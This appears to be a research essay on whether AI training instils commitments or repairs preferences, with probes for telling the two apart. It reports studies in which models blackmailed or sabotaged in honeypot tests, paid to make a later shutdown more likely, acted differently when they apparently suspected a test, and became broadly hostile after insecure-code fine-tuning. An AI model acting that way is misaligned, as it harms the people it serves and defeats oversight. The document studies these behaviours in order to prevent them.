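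The model's advice to others carried over to its own conduct, which is notable because people can give excellent advice about temptations they don't resist. The gym agent, for example, could easily tell somebody else to exercise. But the researchers did not first establish that the model had a strong preference for blackmail or sabotage, so it may not have been reluctant to follow its own advice.

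Another of their findings is more directly relevant to temptation. In one version of the training data, an instruction before the good responses told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training the model to behave well despite this instruction, which made misbehaviour more likely, reduced later misbehaviour more than training without it. This suggests that it is better to train a commitment in the presence of whatever opposes it, much as the CoinRun agent needed to see levels where the coin was not at the end.

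Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to gaps in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They think that in situations outside that training, the model reverted to what it had learned about AI characters from ordinary text, including science fiction. This resembles an agent falling back on its old weights when its plan doesn't cover a choice. They found that just adding descriptions of tools to some training conversations, even tools irrelevant to the request, helped the model improve faster on the honeypots.

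Training on situations close to the tests could also hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. Yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a controlled experiment had a similar result. The model trained on advice did better on a broad assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on artificial honeypots.

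### Whether the lesson belongs to a character

If training gives a system a self-image, its good behaviour may depend on whether it regards itself as that character. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by changing the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

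They also taught models the constitution through documents and asked for their views on various questions. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. This need not mean that a single agent is evading its commitments, because a new name may lead a language model to produce a different character with different values. A person who kept a promise only when addressed by a certain name would seem to be playing a part.

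Later training can weaken what a system has learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from training on documents about a value disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of constitution documents survived reinforcement learning and that the two methods worked well together. The results may be compatible, because that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and so would have rewarded much of what the documents taught. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a study of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, credits fine-tuning on conversations with making traits robust enough to hold in unfamiliar situations.

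### Training an agent not to pay for more time

Another approach is to change a system's preferences about shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that if an agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and meets some other conditions, it won't sacrifice anything to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Petersen's results left open whether training could produce such an agent.

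Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to do so with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row. If it collects coins worth c in the i-th run, its reward is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of lengths available, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one in each of the first four runs. In the fifth run, it multiplies its reward by 0.81 if it chooses the long one again and by 1.23 if it switches. The agent does best if it chooses each length about half the time and collects as much as it can either way.

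A later post on the project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 prompts and tested them on 500 prompts about different kinds of task. The probability that Qwen chose a longer run fell from 99.5 per cent before training to 48.7 per cent afterwards. When options had the same length, Qwen still almost always chose the better one.

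They then gave the models a kind of choice absent from training, in which each model could give up some value to make a later shutdown more likely. As an invented example, suppose a short run is worth 10, a long run is worth 30, and each is equally likely. By giving up 1, the model can raise the chance of a long run to 80 per cent.

| | Short run | Long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 10 | 30 | 20 |
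| Pay to change them | 9 | 29 | 25 |

A model that maximises its expected score would pay, but one with no preference between lengths should refuse, because paying leaves it worse off whichever length it gets. After training, the average probability of paying fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. The share of prompts on which paying was the more likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1 per cent for each model.

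The researchers also used control prompts to check what the models had learned. In one set, influencing shutdown improved the score for every length, so a model without preferences between lengths should still have done it. Qwen tended to do so, but Llama tended not to. Llama seems to have learned something closer to a rule against influencing shutdown. Only the controls show this difference, because the two models' results on the main test look similar. The cookery class and the lessons serve the same purpose in the gym agent example.

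Even Qwen's result was partial, since a model that fully met Thornley's condition would never pay. The choices involved scores described in text, and neither model had to keep working on a long task while somebody prepared to switch it off. The experiments also did not test a rule like Petersen's, under which an agent's choice depends on what it has turned down before. In training, the record of earlier choices affected the reward, but the situation looked the same to the agent each time.

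### When a narrow lesson spreads

The effects of narrow training can also spread much further than its developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

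The code was the same in both cases, so the model can't have learned only a list of acts. It apparently inferred a malicious character from the unexplained insecure code, which is the kind of inference Anthropic worries about in its example about professional help. If harmful acts can teach a model that it is untrustworthy, training it to keep a few commitments might teach it that it is reliable. But that doesn't necessarily follow, because a model may already associate hidden security flaws with malice far more strongly than kept appointments with reliability.

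A model's state before training seems to affect where the lesson spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly across questions. They could predict some of the differences from the internal activity each question produced in the model before the narrow training. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider harm, but found no strong example. This suggests that a developer who wants commitments to generalise should consider the model's existing associations as well as the new examples.

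### Which studies test a commitment

A study tests a commitment only if the trained behaviour goes against some preference the system has. Otherwise, it tests whether the system follows a rule, or how far a newly learned value generalises.

| Study | What opposes the trained behaviour in the test | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Schoen and colleagues | Goals that covert action would serve | A rule under pressure |
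| Li and colleagues, cheese | Nothing | The spread of a value |
| Li and colleagues, replacement | The model's goals and continued use | Closest to a commitment |
| Kutasov and colleagues, honeypots | A strong assigned goal, and sometimes shutdown | Closest to a commitment |
| *Towards shutdownable agents* | A higher expected score | A change in preferences |
| Betley and colleagues | Nothing | The spread of a trait |

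The honeypots come closest because the models often misbehaved in them before training, so the training had something to oppose. But a high rate of blackmail may come from playing out a familiar story, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, rather than from a lasting preference for survival. It is also unclear whether the trained models still had the old preference and resisted it or no longer had it. They were keeping a commitment in the strict sense only if they still had it.

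None of these experiments involves preferences that shift just because time passes. A direct test would train an agent with the gym agent's weights to keep its plans, confirm that it still prefers to break them, and then offer it a choice that its plans did not cover.

### How far the comparison with goals holds

There are good reasons to expect commitments and goals to generalise alike. Developers train both with the same methods, and in both cases the examples fit several lessons. The same remedy, training data that separates those lessons, seems to work for both. Placing coins randomly separated the coin from the end of the level, and describing tools separated good behaviour from ordinary conversation. In the cheese experiment, background documents determined which of two values a model learned from identical examples, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't do the same for a commitment.

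A commitment may even be easier to teach than a goal. Thornley has suggested that a lack of preference between lengths could generalise well because it is simple and developers can easily see which length an agent chose. The project's researchers have yet to test this against other conditions. It is also usually easy to check whether an agent did what it said it would, but much harder to check whether its plan still made sense, so training may produce agents that keep commitments too rigidly.

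The main reason to expect a difference is that an agent can use its intelligence to get around a commitment that only binds it, by finding situations the commitment doesn't cover or reinterpreting the ones it does. When an agent pursues a goal, it can instead use its intelligence to extend that goal to new situations, as the CoinRun agent did competently with the wrong goal. Greater ability would then help a goal to generalise but make a commitment more likely to fail. The policy misuse that Li and colleagues found is consistent with this, although they did not test whether misuse increased with the models' ability.

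The difference should shrink if the system accepts the reasons for its commitment, because it has less motive to look for exceptions. It would also shrink if training changed the opposing preference, as the work on shutdown tries to do. In both cases, the commitment would generalise more like a goal because training would have partly repaired the motives that work against it.

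## What behaviour can reveal about whether an agent is committed or repaired

Training may bind an AI system with commitments, repair its preferences, or do some of each, and an observer usually has only the system's behaviour to judge by. The observer can't tell a commitment from repaired preferences when the commitment covers a choice and prescribes what repaired preferences would choose anyway. At the gym, for instance, the committed agent and the repaired agent both exercise, so watching them there for longer wouldn't tell them apart.

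The observer can learn more from choices that the plan leaves out or gets wrong. A plan gets a choice wrong if, for example, the agent made the plan at date 10 with weights that had already shifted. Omitted choices are the simpler case.

### Three agents and two dates

Suppose an observer offers an agent a choice between 10 units now and 15 units one step later, once at date 0 and again at date 12. The figures are illustrative. Each cell compares the value of the 10 units with the value of the 15.

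| Agent | Date 0 | Date 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1/(1+t), and a commitment that doesn't cover the offer | Takes 10 (10 against 7.5) | Takes 10 (10 against 7.5) |
| Fixed-date evaluation from date 0 | Takes 10 (10 against 7.5) | Takes 15 (0.77 against 1.07) |
| Exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9 | Takes 15 (10 against 13.5) | Takes 15 (10 against 13.5) |

The observer needs to see behaviour at both dates to tell these agents apart. The agent with fixed-date evaluation behaves like the unrepaired agent at date 0 and like the exponential discounter at date 12.

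The only agent in the table that changes its answer has consistent preferences, so a changed answer does not by itself show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent. This agent's answer changes because its weights halve between dates 0 and 1 but fall by only about 7 per cent between dates 12 and 13. The unrepaired agent gives the same answer each time because its curve restarts.

The unrepaired agent's answers would also fit an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5, which is impatient but consistent. The observer can tell the two apart by offering the earlier choice between 10 units at date 12 and 15 at date 13, at both date 10 and date 12. The exponential discounter prefers the 10 both times, while the unrepaired agent switches from the 15 to the 10. But the agent learns about the choice when it is asked at date 10, and if it binds itself before date 12, the observer won't see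 the reversal.

The amounts matter as well as the dates. This table shows how large a reward one step later must be for each agent to be indifferent between it and taking 10 now.

| Date of the offer | Unrepaired | Fixed-date evaluation | Exponential, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 11.11 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 11.11 |
| 8 | 20 | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| 12 | 20 | 10.77 | 11.11 |
| 50 | 20 | 10.20 | 11.11 |

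At date 12, the unrepaired agent and the agent with fixed-date evaluation choose differently exactly when the later reward is between 10.77 and 20. At date 8, the two repaired agents agree on every one-step trade-off. After that, the agent with fixed-date evaluation is the more patient of the two, and someone who first observed it at date 50 might think it hardly discounted.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in tasks that are sure to end, an agent that keeps to hyperbolic weights from a fixed date will eventually prefer whichever of two courses of action brings more total reward before discounting. They prove the same for any exponential discounter that is patient enough. An observer who arrives late may therefore be unable to tell which of these two repairs an agent has had.

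### A commitment that behaves exactly like a repair

Suppose an agent has not changed its preferences but has resolved to choose whatever scores best by its date-0 weights. If it keeps the resolve and values its options honestly, it takes the 10 at date 0 and the 15 at date 12. Its choices match those of the agent with fixed-date evaluation at every date and for every amount, because both agents do the same calculation. A kept commitment to an objective therefore produces the same choices as a repair that adopts that objective.

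Offering to release the agent from its resolve would not distinguish a bound agent from a repaired one either. At date 12, the bound agent has a motive to accept, because it would rather have the 10. If it applies its resolve to every choice, it will still refuse, because accepting is itself a choice, and a bad one by the date-0 weights.

Passing a test on unfamiliar choices shows how far an agent's good behaviour extends, but not what produces it. A committed agent behaves differently from a repaired one only if it slips, perhaps by giving in or by persuading itself that the 15 is worth less than it is. The possibility of a slip is a good reason to care which kind an agent is, although an observer could watch for a long time without seeing one.

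### How much unlimited data would show

The three-agent comparison assumed that the observer knew what each option was worth to the agent. Usually the observer has to work this out too. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, and Skalse and Abate ask what it could achieve with unlimited data. Their observer knows how the agent discounts future rewards and exactly how often it takes each action in each situation. The agent chooses noisily, taking better actions more often, so the observer can infer from the frequencies how much better one action is than another.

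Skalse and Abate first show that a resolute agent's behaviour may have to depend on the date. In their example, the agent can take 2 now or 3 one step later. If it starts at that choice, it takes the 2, since the 3 is worth only 1.5. If it reaches the same choice after two steps, it waits, because valued from the start, the 2 is worth 0.67 and the 3 is worth 0.75. Naive and sophisticated agents never need to take the date into account. If an agent's choice changes with the date while everything else stays the same, this is some evidence that it judges from a fixed starting point. It may do so by resolve or because of a repair, and Skalse and Abate's definition of resolute agents covers both.

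Their main results concern ambiguity. Suppose the observer watches a naive agent with hyperbolic weights choose between a reward now and another one step later. From how often the agent chooses each, the observer infers that it values the sooner reward 2.5 more than the later one. Rewards of 10 now and 15 later would explain this, but so would 4 now and 3 later.

| Possible rewards | Hyperbolic weights at date 0 | After a repair to exponential discounting (0.9) | After a repair to fixed-date evaluation, at date 12 |
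|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now, 15 later | 10 against 7.5 | 10 against 13.5, so it waits | 0.77 against 1.07, so it waits |
| 4 now, 3 later | 4 against 1.5 | 4 against 2.7, so it takes the 4 | 0.31 against 0.21, so it takes the 4 |

Watching the unrepaired agent for longer would not show which row describes it, because the difference is 2.5 in both. Yet the rows lead to opposite predictions about what the agent will do after either repair.

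Theorem 8 in the paper generalises the example to any two discount functions that differ at a delay that could arise in the problem. For any such pair, there is an environment in which, whatever the agent's true rewards are, some other rewards would lead to the same behaviour under one function but different behaviour under the other. The observer therefore can't use what it learns about an agent with one discount function to predict reliably what an agent with the other would do.

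Theorem 9 extends the result beyond such environments to nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. The agent's actions need only be able to affect its chance of reaching some state, but the two discount functions must differ in how much they shrink a reward over a single step. The hyperbolic function used here halves a reward over its first step, so the theorem covers a comparison with exponential discounting by any factor except 0.5.

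Skalse and Abate also describe exactly what remains ambiguous for naive and sophisticated agents. In each situation, the observer can learn how much better one action is than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms. They have no matching result for resolute agents. This case is harder because a resolute agent's behaviour depends on the date but its rewards do not, so a change in rewards that doesn't affect its behaviour at one date may affect it at another.

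This can help the observer. A resolute agent would behave the same way at date 0 with rewards of 10 and 15 as with rewards of 4 and 3, but at date 12 it would wait in one case and not in the other. An observer who knows the agent's weights and starting date can work out both rewards from the choice frequencies at both dates. This also casts some doubt on Theorem 9 as it applies to resolute agents. The printed proof works through the naive case and leaves the others to "analogous reasoning", but for a resolute agent with hyperbolic weights, the proof's change to the rewards cancels out only at the starting date. The theorem may need an extra condition for resolute agents that meet the same choice at several dates.

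All of these theorems assume that the observer knows what each action leads to. An unforeseen choice is harder to interpret, because the observer also has to guess what the agent expects to happen. But a new environment can supply information that the old one could not. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work on how observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity for exponential discounters.

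### When people get things done

Economists have tried to detect time-inconsistent preferences from how long people put things off. They often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simple model that multiplies every future reward by an extra factor β on top of ordinary exponential discounting. A person with β = 1 is consistent, and a lower β means a stronger bias towards the present. Laibson's consumer had a β of 1/2.

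A person may delay a task because she overvalues the present or because she hopes it will be easier tomorrow. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show how hard it is to separate these reasons. In one example, two people each have thirty days to pay a parking fine, and the inconvenience of paying varies randomly from day to day. One has no present bias (β = 1). The other is present-biased (β = 0.8), knows it, and faces a slightly different distribution of inconvenience. If they have not yet paid, their chances of paying on a given day never differ by more than 0.5 per cent. Both have about a 73 per cent chance of paying on the last day if they have waited that long.

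This extends beyond the example. Suppose an observer knows the exact probability that a person will complete a task in each period, and these probabilities never fall as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that, for any value of β, some distribution of costs and benefits explains these probabilities, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. The result holds even though they assume that the distribution is the same in every period, which makes the observer's job easier.

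An observer could estimate β by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In another example, the person is perfectly consistent and her payoffs follow a uniform distribution. An observer who knows the mean and variance of her payoffs but assumes one of four other standard shapes would estimate β at anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.82. Some of these wrong models fit the data almost perfectly, so the observer would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

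The observer could learn more by asking each day what the person would pay to keep her options open. This amount should fall quickly near the deadline if she is waiting for an easier day, because she is running out of chances, and more slowly if she is merely impatient. In the example, five periods of such data reveal almost nothing about β, but twenty are enough to estimate it closely if the observer already knows the person's long-run discount factor.

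### Changed plans and the demand for commitment

Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose a snack a week ahead, and about half chose a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again a week later, only about a fifth did. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) argue in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that even this change of plan, which looks like more direct evidence, doesn't prove that anybody's preferences were inconsistent.

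They imagine a person who, four times in five, will enjoy the unhealthy snack more by 1 unit. One time in five she will feel overfull, and the healthy snack will be better by 5 units. If she has to choose in advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so she picks it. A week later she knows her mood, and 80 per cent of the time she switches to the unhealthy snack. Her preferences are consistent, and she switches only because she has new information.

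Strack and Taubinsky prove that, roughly speaking, observed choices rule out consistent preferences only if a person chooses something in advance that she is certain to reject later in favour of the same alternative. They also show that ruling out inconsistent preferences is even harder. This makes a repair hard to certify, since choices that look consistent are also compatible with an inconsistency that they did not reveal.

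Her attitude to commitment could settle the matter, even though her change of plan does not. Deciding on the day lets her choose whichever snack suits her mood, which is worth 0.8 more to her than being bound to the healthy one, so she would pay to avoid commitment. A person who expects to give in to temptation, and now wishes she wouldn't, would pay to be bound.

Paying for a commitment device is therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence that an agent does not regard itself as repaired. Strack and Taubinsky note that their framework leaves out people for whom self-control takes effort, and such a person might pay to remove a temptation she would have resisted anyway. A lack of demand reveals much less, because a naive agent sees no need for a device and a resolute one may trust its own resolve. Piermont's work on unawareness suggests that an agent may also want to keep its freedom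 if it suspects there are options it has not thought of, even if its preferences badly need restraining.

Strack and Taubinsky find that an observer can measure inconsistency precisely by asking how much a person would pay for one option over another, in advance and again on the day. This works if her enjoyment of money is separate from her enjoyment of the options and doesn't vary with her mood. To use the method on an artificial agent, an observer needs something the agent values just as steadily.

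### Probes an observer could use

The most direct test is to offer new trade-offs at varied dates, with amounts in the range where the agents differ. If an agent takes the 10 at date 12 and has no other reason to want it then, it is unlikely to be evaluating its options from a fixed date 0. If it takes the 15, it looks repaired, but the observer still has to rule out that it foresaw this choice and bound itself to take the 15.

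An agent is unlikely to have a list of planned answers to offers drawn at random from a very large range, but it could still be following a simple rule, such as waiting whenever the later reward is at least 1.1 times as large as the earlier one. At date 12, with an earlier reward of 10, that rule gives the same answer as fixed-date evaluation except when the later reward is between 10.77 and 11. Changing the kind of choice, such as by offering an effort followed by a benefit, would reveal the rule more quickly than changing the amounts. Each new kind of choice is most informative the first time, because afterwards the agent can expect more like it.

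With an AI system, the observer could avoid this by putting each question to a fresh copy, but each copy has to know the date. If a copy of the agent with fixed-date evaluation assumes every question arrives at date 0, it will always choose the 10, and the observer will conclude that it hasn't been repaired.

Another test is to offer to remove the binding. Suppose a contract stops the agent from taking the 10 at date 12. An unrepaired agent would pay up to 2.5 units to cancel the contract, since it values the 10 at 10 and the 15 at 7.5. An agent with fixed-date evaluation would not pay for the option to take the 10. It might still accept a free release because the extra freedom could be useful, so the observer should look at what the agent does afterwards.

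If somebody suddenly cancels the contract, the agent may suspect that the 15 will never arrive, and then even a repaired agent would be sensible to take the 10. An unrepaired agent that has waited many times may look repaired because it keeps waiting out of habit for a while after its release. An agent that foresaw the release may have resolved to keep waiting after the contract ended. A system that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone, as OpenAI's o3 model sometimes seemed to do in the anti-scheming tests. If the agent is bound only by its own resolve, or by training spread through its parameters, the observer has no separate contract to cancel.

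The observer can also make **paired offers across plans**, asking the agent to price the same trade under commitments it made at different dates. In the earlier example, the agent would buy a date-13 unit for up to 0.93 of a date-12 unit under one plan and sell it for as little as 0.75 under the other.

An agent can have different buying and selling prices without having a conflict. If it has a preferential gap, or is merely cautious, it may refuse to buy above 0.75 and refuse to sell below 0.93. It trades too little, but nobody can profit by trading with it in both directions. An agent that will buy at a higher price than it sells for is more worrying. If the observer never finds such prices, the agent may still be unrepaired, because it may have foreseen the probe and netted its plans. A repaired agent could also fail the probe if its copies count time from different starting dates.

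### Measuring consistency in language models

These probes work only if an agent's preferences are stable enough that a change between two dates is informative. If a language model's answer depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options, an apparent reversal may be noise. Researchers have disagreed about how stable language models' preferences are.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted a single scale of value to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and reached the influential conclusion that larger models have more coherent preferences. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a scale is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also predict choices in new cases. To test the claim, they took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven. Models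 then chose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes. A model passes for a given ladder and comparison outcome if it never becomes less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improves.

Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent, although the models nearly always identified the better of two versions on the same ladder. Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped.

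| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere along a ladder counts as a failure. The models did better on more forgiving measures, where their choices mostly rose with the quality of the outcome. Some of the failures might come from preferential gaps, which would allow a model to choose A over B and later B over a slightly improved A. Ajayi and colleagues treat this pattern as intransitive, and their forced choices had no option to indicate a gap.

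*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the one listed first, each label should get half the probability. An even split could also come from a gap in the model's preferences, so a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the split changes.

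The tests in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) resemble the probes more closely. They gave eight models six kinds of trade-off and varied the intensity of each scenario to see when a model would stop choosing the option with the most points. Choices depended reliably on intensity in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, and only 15 of those had a switching point within the range tested. A probe that looks for a shift in the switching point between two dates would have nothing to measure in most combinations.

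*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses something like paired offers. Given a description of a person's tastes, a model judges items on their own and items with prices attached. No single set of dollar values fits both kinds of answer. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the result doesn't directly concern their own. But if inconsistent judgments like these led a model to use inconsistent prices, it could look as if it were following two conflicting plans.

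A model's answers may have little to do with what it does, even when they are consistent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted value scales to the choices of seven models, which predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

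Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the work could do better, since what they wrote after a plea for special effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. Some consequences also affected their work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no sponsor.

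The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although the effect of harmful outcomes suggests that they did not simply ignore it. Either way, an observer cannot assume that a model will work for something just because it chooses it in a questionnaire. This makes it harder to measure how much a model values release from a commitment. The method that Strack and Taubinsky recommend for people requires comparing release with something else that matters to the agent, and Zhou and Ackerman did not find such a thing among the outcomes they offered.

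### Looking inside the model

Researchers can record and alter an AI system's internal activity, which is much harder to do with people. In principle, the resulting evidence could distinguish between agents that behave identically. At date 12, a system that is only bound might still conclude that the 10 is more attractive and then override it, whereas a repaired system would not reach that conclusion.

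Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, that handle choices between sooner and later rewards. Several methods identified the same group of layers in the middle and upper part of the network. A simple classifier using the activity in one of these, layer 26, told short-term preferences from long-term ones with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Adding a suitable signal at layer 22 raised the odds that the model would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times. The researchers describe the evidence for this kind of control as suggestive.

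The same signal had much less effect at layer 26, where the preference was easiest to read. Finding an impatient preference inside a model therefore doesn't show that it affects the model's choices. The model may represent the impatient answer for another reason, such as predicting what an impatient person would do.

The model's behaviour was also less orderly than its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet. About half the time, it chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, and its choice depended mainly on which option came first. Several much larger models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not examine those models' internal activity. Their findings about internal activity come from one small model and one kind of financial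 choice, and the study did not cover commitments.

Altering a model internally is like cancelling a contract, and it has a similar weakness as a test. If a researcher disables a component and the system starts taking the 10, the component may have been suppressing an old preference for the 10, which would mean the system was only committed. But the component may instead have been what made a repaired system value the 15, in which case the researcher has undone the repair.
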